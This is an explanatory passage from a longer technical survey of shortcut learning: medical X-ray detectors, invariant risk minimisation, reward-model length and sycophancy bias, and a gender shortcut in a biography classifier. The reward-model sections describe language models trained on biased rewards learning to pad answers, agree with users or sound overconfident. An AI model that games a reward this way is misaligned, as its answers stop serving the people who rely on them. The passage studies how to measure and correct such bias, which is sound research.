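| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the rates are equal, knowing the hospital doesn't help prediction, and the network does as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. If the rates differ in either direction, its score at the training hospitals rises and exceeds its score in Indiana. In the two most extreme sets, predicting from the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76.

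The evidence that the shortcut made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker. Scores there fall from 0.732 to 0.641, but Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the margin of error on each score is about 0.09. In the first table, the network trained on both hospitals had the highest score in Indiana, though its lead was within the margin of error. The experiment does show that the link inflated scores at the hospitals where the networks were trained, so a hospital that relied on those scores would expect too much of the detector.

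### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020 several research groups trained COVID-19 detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way, on 408 positive images collected from scientific papers and websites and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images, which came from a single region, also did poorly on the first dataset.

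The researchers considered other reasons for the drop. Simpler networks, which some researchers expected to be less prone to shortcuts, did no better. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some "positive" X-rays may have shown no visible disease, but the drop remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

They then intervened on the images, first by swapping the left/right markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's odds as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended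 to be in the positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These experiments show that the trained network's output depends on the markers and the patient's position, at least in these images. The training experiment by Zech and colleagues can't show which parts of an image matter.

Some shortcuts also keep working at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, about as well at new hospitals as at the original one. If infected patients are more likely to be men at every hospital, a detector could use sex as a shortcut and still pass a test on data from a new hospital. Good performance there therefore doesn't rule out a shortcut, although a drop in performance is a sign of one.

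Better data collection can help avoid some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a follow-up study of COVID-19 datasets, found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists. It found neither shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals.

### Searching for causes by comparing environments

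If shortcuts fail when the setting changes, researchers may be able to find causes by looking for relationships that hold in every setting. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. If Y depends on its direct causes through the same equation in every environment, then a prediction of Y from those causes should have the same coefficients and the same spread of errors everywhere, whatever happens to the other variables.

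For a set S of candidate variables, the hypothesis to test is that, in every environment e,

Yᵉ = μ + γ·Xᵉ + εᵉ,

where the coefficients γ are the same everywhere and are zero for variables outside S, and the error εᵉ is independent of the variables in S and has the same distribution everywhere. The simpler version of the procedure works as follows:

1. For every possible set S, fit one regression of Y on S to the data from all environments together.
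2. Check whether the errors have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the others, and reject S if they clearly don't.
3. Report the variables that belong to every set that survives.

At a 5% significance level, the test rejects the true set of direct causes at most 5% of the time. When it doesn't reject that set, the final answer contains nothing outside it. So the chance of including a false cause is at most 5%, if the model's assumptions hold.

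In a small example with two towns, smoke exposure X₁ causes lung damage Y, which causes coughing X₂. The equations are Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = Y + noise, where both noise terms have variance 1. The towns differ only in the variance of exposure, which is 1 in the first and 4 in the second.

| Variables used | Best prediction, first town | Best prediction, second town | Error variance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
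| None | 0 | 0 | 2 and 5 | Rejected |
| Exposure | X₁ | X₁ | 1 and 1 | Survives |
| Coughing | 0.67·X₂ | 0.83·X₂ | 0.67 and 0.83 | Rejected |
| Both | 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂ | 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | Survives |

Exposure is the only variable in both surviving sets, so it is the answer. It is also the right one.

Usefully, the method gives no answer when the data can't support one. If there is only one environment, the empty set passes the test and the method identifies no causes. Researchers don't need to know what makes the environments different, but they must assume that none of the differences acts directly on Y. The basic version also assumes that no hidden variable influences both Y and its causes. The number of sets to test doubles with every added variable, and an X-ray has tens of thousands of pixels, none of which is a meaningful candidate for a cause on its own.

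### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, adapted the idea to images by having the network find the variables itself. They divide the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an image into a few numbers, and a classifier w, which turns those numbers into a prediction. Let Rᵉ be the average error, or risk, in environment e. Ordinary training chooses Φ and w to minimise the sum of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over the training environments. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) minimises the same sum, but with a condition:

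for every training environment e, no other classifier has a lower risk than w when applied to Φ.

In other words, refitting the classifier on any one environment, with Φ fixed, would not reduce its error there. For common measures of error, this means that the average label of images with a given value of Φ is the same in every environment.

This is hard to compute, because checking the condition requires solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the classifier as multiplication by w = 1 and adds a penalty:

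minimise Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ], summed over the training environments.

If the slope isn't zero, multiplying all predictions by some other number would reduce the error in that environment. The weight λ determines how much this matters compared with accuracy.

### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, which they coloured to make colour a shortcut. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the label at random for a quarter of the images. In the training environments, they coloured most images with label 1 red and most with label 0 green. The colour disagreed with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

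The digit's shape therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time everywhere. Colour does so 80% and 90% of the time in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. These are the average accuracies over ten runs:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
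| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour. Its 87.4% training accuracy is higher than the 85% that colour and shape together allow, so it probably also memorised some of the random label flips. The network trained with IRM was less accurate in training, but in the test it was nearly as accurate as a network given no colour information.

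*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) uses a simplified version that shows why. Shape X₁, colour X₂ and label Y are each 1 or −1, and error is half the squared difference between prediction and label. If the prediction is c·X₁, the slope in the penalty is c² − 0.5c in both training environments, so it is zero in both when c = 0.5. If the prediction is c·X₂, the slope is c² − 0.6c in one environment and c² − 0.8c in the other, so both slopes are zero only when c = 0 and the prediction doesn't use colour.

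But the penalty only favours shape over colour if λ is large enough. With c = 0.7, the slopes for colour are 0.07 and −0.07, which gives a total penalty of 0.0098·λ. The total error is 0.51 for colour and 0.75 for shape, so the method selects shape only if λ is above about 24. Someone who chose λ by accuracy in the training environments would prefer a smaller value, and the method would then select colour.

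### When the penalty misses a shortcut

Two environments are enough to expose a single shortcut such as colour, but real images may contain many. In the pneumonia study, traces of the hospital appeared all over the image, and there were only two training hospitals. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and others, the environmental features, have a relation that varies. If everything is linear, IRM recovers the right predictor when there are more environments than environmental features. With fewer, its solution relies on environmental features, and some predictor using only those features satisfies IRM's condition with a lower training error than the right one. This happens because a combination of several unstable features can happen to be stable across a few environments.

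The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can closely match the right predictor on images like those in training, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one on images from a sufficiently different environment. The penalty depends only on training images, so it is close to zero for this predictor. If the environmental features have the opposite relation to the label in the new environment, the predictor's accuracy there falls almost to zero. The result proves that such predictors exist, but it doesn't show that training usually finds them.

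IRMv1 has a further weakness, because rescaling is a crude test of whether a classifier is optimal. Kamath and colleagues changed the simplified digits so that the label noise is 10% and colour disagrees with the label 20% and 25% of the time in training. The following predictor has zero penalty:

- If shape and colour agree, predict 0.956 in the direction they both indicate.
- If they disagree, predict 0.294 in the direction of the shape.

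This predictor uses colour. In both training environments it is slightly too confident when shape and colour agree and not confident enough when they disagree. These errors cancel, so rescaling its predictions would not reduce the loss. Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help, because the two quantities that have to match both change linearly with the colour-disagreement rate. If they match at two rates, they match at all of them.

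When colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, this predictor's error is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the full IRM condition. In this example, all three predictors still give the same yes-or-no answers because shape is the stronger signal. The harm is misplaced confidence, which would matter to a doctor deciding whether to order another test.

*Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) points out that when data are limited, a model with enough features can fit every training example perfectly using shortcuts alone. Its training error is then zero in every environment, so a penalty calculated from that error does not detect the shortcuts.

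### Benchmarks

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared IRM and seven other specialised methods with ordinary training. The comparison used 45,900 networks trained on seven image datasets, each tested on an environment left out of its training. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and IRM 66.0%, and no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports a similar result on five of the datasets, with 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for IRM.

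Whether IRM beat ordinary training on the coloured digits depended on how the researchers chose settings such as λ. When they picked the settings that worked best on held-out images from the training environments, ordinary training scored 52.0% and IRM 51.8%, averaged over the three possible test environments. When they used images from the test environment instead, ordinary training scored 58.5% and IRM 70.2%. IRM could find the better solution, but the researchers could not identify it with this procedure without data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider choosing settings on test-environment images a valid benchmark, because in practice nobody has data from the new environment in advance.

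The average over all seven datasets is weaker evidence against IRM than it looks. As Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, coloured digits is the only one of the seven in which the environment changes the relation between image and label. In the others, the environment mostly changes how the images look, for example from photographs to cartoons, so there are few shortcuts for IRM to remove. The results still show that IRM is not a general remedy for poor performance in new settings, and that good baselines matter. Ordinary training did better than in earlier papers, probably because of larger networks, more varied training images and careful tuning.

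### Stable is not the same as causal

A feature can be stable without being a cause. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of these patients often show one. Zech and colleagues warn that a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the network might do well at all of them. It would then miss the patients who still need a diagnosis, those who arrive in the emergency department with a collapsed lung and no tube yet. Comparing hospitals wouldn't expose this shortcut unless one of them X-rayed its patients before treatment.

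Peters and colleagues note that even causes need not give stable predictions if they are indirect or if some of the direct causes are left out. Suppose that hours worked in a mine damage the lungs through the dust that miners inhale. In a mine that issues masks, miners inhale less dust per hour, so the same number of hours predicts less damage, even though hours are a cause of damage in both mines.

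Stability also isn't always worth having. In the example with the two towns, adding coughing to the prediction halves the error variance, even though coughing is an effect of lung damage. If a third town recorded coughs less reliably, with a noise variance of 4, the same prediction would have an error variance of 1.25, and predicting from exposure alone would be better. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) makes this point about symptoms in general. A predictor based on causes limits the worst-case error, but leaving out a symptom wastes information if its relation to the disease hasn't changed.

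Looking for features that cause the label may be the wrong approach for X-rays. Pneumonia makes the lungs look cloudy, not the other way round. If a link counts as spurious whenever the feature doesn't act on the label, then the sign that radiologists look for is spurious. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word "spurious" for this reason. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that the causal direction depends on where the label comes from. If it comes from a person who looked at the image, the image is a cause of the label. If it comes from a biopsy, the image and the label are both results of the disease. The pneumonia labels are an example of the first case because they came from radiologists' reports, and the Spanish COVID-19 labels are an example of the second because they came from laboratory tests. In either case, a hospital wants a feature that depends on the disease and not on how the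 hospital handles its patients.

### Medical images and invariance methods in 2025 and 2026

Larger models have not removed the problem. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports that image models pretrained on large collections need fewer examples and perform better overall, but still learn shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) studies shortcuts in a model that combines medical images with text. Doctors can't find every shortcut by inspecting images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists visible ones, such as surgical markings on skin, and describes networks that use cues people can't see.

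Most remedies try to remove the shortcut from the network's representation. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares methods that try to separate disease features from the rest. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* proposes correcting the predictions instead. It treats a shortcut as a difference between groups of images in how common the disease is, and calibrates each group's predictions as if the disease were equally common in every group.

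The pneumonia data show why this might work. If a shadow on the lung were ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others, then by Bayes' rule a patient with the shadow would have an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images are positive, but only an 11% chance at NIH, where 1.2% are. A network that recognises the hospital can learn both numbers, and each is correct for its own hospital. At a hospital where 5% of images are positive, the chance would be 34%, so neither number would be right. Calibrating both groups to a common rate removes the difference and keeps the evidence from the shadow.

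However, someone has to identify the groups first, which is difficult if the shortcut is invisible. The correction also doesn't work for the early COVID-19 datasets. All the infected patients came from one source and all the uninfected patients from another, so there is no way to tell a sign of disease from a sign of the source.

Recent work on invariance still has some of the old difficulties. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) still uses coloured digits with disagreement rates of 10%, 20% and 90%, and chooses its settings using data from the test environment. Its scores on this task therefore don't show how well the method would do without that data. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) belongs to a line of work that includes methods for inferring unrecorded environments from other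 information. *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) applies related ideas to language models that learn to reason from other models' outputs.

Some newer methods use extra information about which features should and shouldn't matter. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* considers a researcher who has several candidate sets of stable features and a few labelled examples from the new setting, which can help to choose among them. *GRIT* (2025) adds 256 pairs of images to the coloured-digits task, each showing the same digit in both colours. Each pair is in effect an experiment on colour, because a network whose prediction changes within the pair must be using colour. This is stronger evidence than two environments can provide, so the paper cautions that its results aren't directly comparable with those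 of methods that lack such pairs. Pairs are easy to make when a researcher has added the colour. Producing the X-ray that a patient would have had at another hospital is much harder, because the scanner, positioning and marker would have to change while the disease stayed exactly the same.

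## Reward models and response length: measuring effects with imperfect rewrites

Changing one attribute while leaving the rest alone is easier with text than with X-rays. A language model can rewrite a long answer as a short one, though it usually changes other things too. Researchers have used such rewrites to study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training.

A reward model takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number R(x, y). Developers usually train it on pairs of answers that people have compared. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

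1 / (1 + e^−(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂))),

so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. Training adjusts R to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback), or sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score (best-of-n).

If the preferred answers in the training pairs tend to be longer, the reward model's score may rise with length even when the extra words add nothing. A language model trained on that score may learn to pad its answers. Padding is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving the answer. Another form is sycophancy, or agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

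### Why average scores mislead

Comparing the average scores of long and short answers can misstate the effect of length on a reward model's score. People who take care over an answer may write more and also make fewer mistakes. If so, care is a confounder, and long answers would score higher on average even if the reward model responded only to accuracy. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) calls this comparison the naive estimator. More data does not correct the error, because the estimate converges on the difference in average scores rather than the effect of length.

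The quantity they want is a treatment effect. Let W be 1 if an answer has the attribute of interest, such as being long, and 0 if it doesn't. Let Y(1) and Y(0) be two versions of the same answer that differ only in that attribute. The average treatment effect is

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))],

where E stands for the average over prompts and answers. The effect on the treated (ATT) is the same average over answers that already have the attribute, and the effect on the untreated (ATU) is the average over those that don't. The ATE is the mean of the two, weighted by the share of answers in each group.

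The effect of length can differ a lot between short and long answers. Lengthening a terse answer might raise its score by much more than shortening a rambling one would lower it. A developer who worries that a language model will learn to pad short answers should look at the average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU), which here is the average effect of lengthening short answers.

Anyone can run the reward model R on any text, so there is no uncertainty about R itself. The difficulty is that the dataset contains only one version of each answer.

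### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues have a language model, GPT-4o, write the missing version. Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), works as follows:

1. Label each answer as having the attribute or not.
2. Ask GPT-4o to switch the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Ask it to switch the attribute back in the rewritten text.
4. Score both rewrites, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
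5. Average these differences over the answers that originally had the attribute to get the ATT, and over the others to get the ATU.

The calculation leaves out the original answer's score because a rewrite can change more than length. In one of the paper's examples, a sloppily punctuated answer about the history of first-person shooter games scored 0.117, and GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155. GPT-4o had also tidied the text, so the 0.038 increase reflects both changes. When GPT-4o shortened the longer version, the score was still 0.147, so only about 0.007 of the increase came from length.

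To see how the errors cancel, suppose a reward model gives 1 point for the attribute and 2 points for clean spelling. Half the original answers contain typos, whether or not they have the attribute, and every rewrite removes all typos. The true effect of the attribute is 1. The average scores are:

| Original answer | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two rewrites |
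|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Lacks the attribute | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

With one rewrite, the missing typos hide the effect in the top row and double its measured size in the bottom row. With two rewrites, both texts are free of typos, so spelling doesn't affect the comparison.

A single rewrite can still give the right ATE by luck. If half the answers have the attribute, the average of 0 and 2 is 1, which is correct. If 80% have it, the estimate falls to 0.4. A plausible ATE is therefore weak evidence that the rewrites changed only the intended attribute.

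### When the side changes don't cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, RATE is unbiased and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers. They do not claim that real rewrites always meet these assumptions.

One assumption is that the side changes are the same whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute. Suppose instead that GPT-4o fixes typos when adding the attribute but not when removing it. For answers that start with the attribute, the version without it keeps its typos and scores 1 on average, while the version with the attribute restored has no typos and scores 3, so RATE estimates an effect of 2. For the other answers the estimate is still 1, because the first rewrite has already removed the typos.

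Length is vulnerable to this problem because a model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop them when it shortens one. These changes depend on the direction of the rewrite, so they don't cancel, and the estimate combines the effects of more words and more information. This is partly a matter of definition, since "longer" could mean more detail or the same content in more words. The instruction to the rewriter determines which effect RATE measures.

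The formal assumption also requires the first rewrite to replace all of the original's incidental features. If each rewrite, whether it added or removed the attribute, fixed only half of the remaining typos, the example would give estimates of 1.25 for answers with the attribute and 0.75 for those without.

Lost information causes a similar problem. In one of the paper's examples, the original answer summarises treatments for anxiety. GPT-4o's unhelpful version is "There are pills and talking", and when it tries to make that helpful again, it writes a request for more details. The original scores 0.164, the unhelpful version 0.047 and the second rewrite 0.040. RATE compares the two rewrites, so it records a slightly negative effect of helpfulness. Comparing the original with the unhelpful version gives a gain of 0.117, which is surely closer to the truth here. GPT-4o received neither the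 prompt nor the original answer in the second step, so it could not restore the missing information. For three of the seven helpful answers the paper prints for this attribute, the second rewrite scores below the unhelpful version.

The other assumption is that the side changes add to the reward without interacting with the attribute. Suppose the attribute adds one point to the reward, but only in text without typos. Its true average effect on the original answers is 0.5, because half of them have typos. RATE compares clean text with clean text, so its estimate is 1. That is correct for text in GPT-4o's style, but it would mislead a developer who wants to score messy human writing.

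### Tests with planted correlations

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a case where they already knew the answer. They treated the output of a classifier that scores the sentiment of film reviews as a reward, since length should have almost no effect on that score. They assembled 11 sets of about 9,100 reviews in which length was increasingly linked to sentiment. In the first set, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long, while in the last, every positive review was long and every negative one was short.

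The naive estimate of length's effect rose steadily across the series. In the last set, length and sentiment were perfectly correlated, so the naive estimate equaled the whole difference between positive and negative reviews. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero throughout.

A similar test used 5,148 answers in which the researchers linked helpfulness to complexity. The naive estimate of helpfulness's effect again rose as the link grew stronger, while the estimates from rewrites stayed nearly constant. Nobody knows the true effect, so the test shows only that RATE is stable, since a method with a constant bias would also pass.

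The researchers also made typos correlate with whether a review begins with a vowel, which should hardly affect its score. One review that began with "Imagine" and contained several typos scored 0.064. It was rewritten to begin with "Picture", which also removed the typos, and scored 0.096. Rewriting that version to begin with a vowel again gave a score of 0.095. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that opening with a vowel lowers the score by 0.032, while comparing the two rewrites gives a difference of only 0.001.

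The researchers then applied RATE to three widely used reward models:

- For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the naive estimate overstated the effect of length. Part of its reputation for favouring long answers may come from the evaluation data.
- OffsetBias was designed to correct several biases of FsfairX, including length. It removed the remaining effect of length, but it also lowered the scores of complex answers.
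- ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalise complexity.

The paper reports these effects in a chart, but its sample answers allow a rough calculation for ArmoRM. Across eight randomly chosen answers to general-knowledge questions, the average length effect is 0.019 with a single rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they show how much of an apparent effect can come from the rewriter tidying the text.

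Poor evaluation does not fully explain length bias, though. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They lengthened steps without changing the reasoning, either by repeating text or by having a language model rewrite the steps more wordily. The longer steps consistently got higher scores. As with any single rewrite, the wordier versions may also have improved the style. Repetition is better evidence because it adds length without improving the style.

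### Counterfactual invariance

Measuring a bias leaves open how to train a reward model without it. Several recent methods start from a definition by Veitch, D’Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be an attribute that shouldn't matter, and let X(z) be the text as it would have been with Z set to z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

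f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

This is stricter than an ATE of zero, because length could raise some answers' scores and lower others' by the same amount. It also differs from invariance across environments, because it concerns what happens to a single text when someone changes it.

Training data rarely contain both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues looked for consequences of the definition that they could test in ordinary data. These depend on how the data arose. If the text causes the label, as when someone reads an answer and rates it, an invariant predictor's output should be statistically independent of Z, provided that the way people selected the data did not create a link between Z and the label. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer picks a star rating and then writes the review, the output should be independent of Z among texts with the same label.

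Independence is necessary for invariance under these assumptions, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point to long answers about mathematics and short answers about history, and 0 to all others. If half the long answers and half the short ones are about mathematics, and the rest are about history, both groups have the same distribution of scores, even though changing an answer's length would always change its score.

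### Penalising a named attribute

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, turned the independence condition into a training penalty. They group answers by length, or by another attribute chosen in advance, and measure how far apart the groups' distributions are using the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when the distributions match. Training minimises the usual preference loss plus λ times the total discrepancy. The unconditional version of the penalty compares all answers, while the conditional version compares preferred answers only with preferred ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

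Their sycophancy experiment shows why the choice matters. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. An ideal reward model that gave every preferred answer 1 and every rejected answer 0 would average 0.8 on answers with the phrase and 0.2 on those without it. The unconditional penalty would penalize the model for this difference even though the phrase had no effect on its scores, while the conditional penalty would be zero.

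After training language models on the different rewards, the researchers sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. They report the share of prompts on which all 50 contained the phrase:

- ordinary reward model: 92.67%
- unconditional penalty: 62.64%
- conditional penalty: 19.78%

However, the template for these prompts always has the user suggest the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was true. The experiment shows that the penalty can stop the model from habitually using a phrase, but it doesn't test whether the model would stop agreeing with users who are wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) separates agreement with correct users from agreement with mistaken ones, and finds statistically significant sycophancy in all five reward models tested, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest.

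The conditional version isn't always better. Wang and colleagues also trained models to classify reviews after selecting the data so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food or music. These are the average accuracies on reviews that mention the concept:

| Reviews | Ordinary reward model | Conditional penalty | Unconditional penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 74% | 58% | 88% |
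| Shoes | 67% | 82% | 65% |

On film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the measured bias the most, but the classifier trained with it was not much more accurate than guessing between two labels. A classifier that guesses at random has no bias towards any concept, so a low bias score means little without the classifier's accuracy.

Confounding is a problem here too. Wang and colleagues' causal diagram implies that the parts of an answer that length doesn't affect are independent of length. That is false if careful people write answers that are both longer and more accurate. A reward model that scored only accuracy would then give long answers higher scores on average, and the unconditional penalty would push this naive difference towards zero. The model could reduce the penalty by starting to mark down long answers.

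Zheng and colleagues also specified in advance that length was the feature to correct for. They subtracted from the reward model's score both a penalty proportional to length and the output of a second network trained to capture the part of the score that varies with length. The corrected model then chose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 44.8% to 49.2%, and the average length of the chosen solutions fell from 556 to 313 tokens (pieces of words). With only the length penalty, accuracy stayed at 44.8%, so the gain came from more than choosing shorter solutions.

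### Naming what should matter instead

Because a developer may not know every shortcut in advance, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, ask a language model to list the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance. Their method, Crome, adds two kinds of artificial pairs to the training data. In the first kind, a language model improves or worsens an answer on one listed attribute, and the better version gets the preference label. The second kind combines two answers with an unrelated question and has the label "tie".

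The ties serve a purpose similar to RATE's second rewrite. When a language model makes an answer clearer, it may also make it longer, and the reward model could learn to reward length. Both versions are useless as answers to an unrelated question, so a reward model that still scores the longer one higher is responding to something other than relevance, which the tie label discourages.

Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. With Gemma-2-9B as the base model and answers scored in pairs, accuracy was 81.2% for ordinary training, 82.5% for an earlier method called RRM and 87.8% for Crome. The largest gains were on safety and reasoning. In the Bradley–Terry version, however, Crome scored lower than RRM on difficult chat questions, at 65.8% compared with 69.2%.

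They also compared the methods on *reWordBench* (2025), which alters questions and answers without changing their meaning. That paper found that changing only the format of mathematical answers could cut a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. Crome did better than the other methods on 21 of 23 kinds of alteration, but its accuracy still fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, close to RRM's 21.5%. Its lead on the altered texts therefore comes mostly from being more accurate on the original texts, and only a little from being less sensitive to the alterations.

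Crome depends on the language model's list of good attributes, though it needs no list of spurious ones. If the list of good attributes included "thoroughness", the reward model could still learn to favor longer answers. The paper's theoretical guarantee also assumes that changing a good attribute never changes a spurious one. This assumption fails for length whenever adding a missing fact makes an answer longer.

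### Can a network find the split by itself?

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without either list. Their method, CausalRM, divides the network's internal representation of an answer into parts called causal and non-causal. The reward depends only on the causal part, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. Another network is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while training removes from that part whatever makes the prediction possible. Another component reconstructs the original representation from both parts, to keep information from being lost.

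It is hard to see why this method should assign length to the correct part. If length predicts preferences in the training data, the method removes it from the non-causal part, and the preference loss favours keeping it in the causal part. "Causal" here means useful for predicting the recorded preferences, and a good shortcut is useful for that too. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features are causal.

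The results are nevertheless good. In one test, Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, but equally often to both in the test data. The added phrases lowered the accuracy of an ordinary reward model by 11.4 points and that of CausalRM by 1.7. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits the information in the representation but doesn't divide it into causal and non-causal parts, lost 4.0 points, so most of the protection may come from the limit rather than the division. The test is also an easy one, because the phrase is always the same few words at the start of the answer.

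The evidence on length is weaker. Yang and colleagues grouped preferred mathematical solutions by length and compared the groups' average scores. The averages varied little for CausalRM, with a standard deviation of 0.03, while other reward models gave clearly lower scores to longer solutions. But this is the naive comparison again, and longer solutions may belong to harder problems, so neither result shows whether length itself affects the score. Rewriting the solutions in both directions would be a better test.

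### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

An accurate estimate of a reward model's bias doesn't show how a language model trained on that reward will behave. Reber and colleagues list this as a limit of RATE. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward reduced by λ points per 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. With λ = 0, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift.

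Their explanation is that the reward model still rewarded other features that correlate with quality in its training data, such as a confident tone. Once longer answers no longer raised the reward, training relied more on those features. OffsetBias, which lost its length bias but gave complex answers lower scores, may be a related case, although RATE measured only the reward model and not a language model trained on it.

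Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. This is true even if researchers know the true quality of every answer in the set, because training leads the language model to write different answers from the ones they examined. They surveyed 30 published correction methods and found that none came with the evidence needed to rule out such a shift. They recommend optimising at least two language models against the corrected reward, either by training or by best-of-n selection, and measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the resulting answers.

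## Gender in an occupation classifier: information a model holds and information it uses

In the reward-model experiments, researchers changed a text and measured how its score moved. Researchers with access to a network's activations can also look for a shortcut inside the network and remove it there. A common test case is Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labelled with each person's occupation and gender.

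In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) made two datasets from biographies of professors and nurses. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts occupation perfectly. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. They then trained a linear classifier on only the ambiguous set to predict occupation from the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

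On the balanced set, the classifier's answers matched the person's occupation 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. Since the four groups are the same size, these figures imply that it correctly labeled about 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but just under 25% of the female professors and male nurses.

The early COVID-19 datasets had the same problem, because the source of an X-ray predicted its label perfectly. More biographies of male professors and female nurses wouldn't help, and neither would comparing environments in which the two labels always agree.

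### Reading gender off the activations

To check whether the language model's activations contain gender, a researcher can train a probe. If x stands for the activations on a biography, training chooses weights w and a constant b so that

1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

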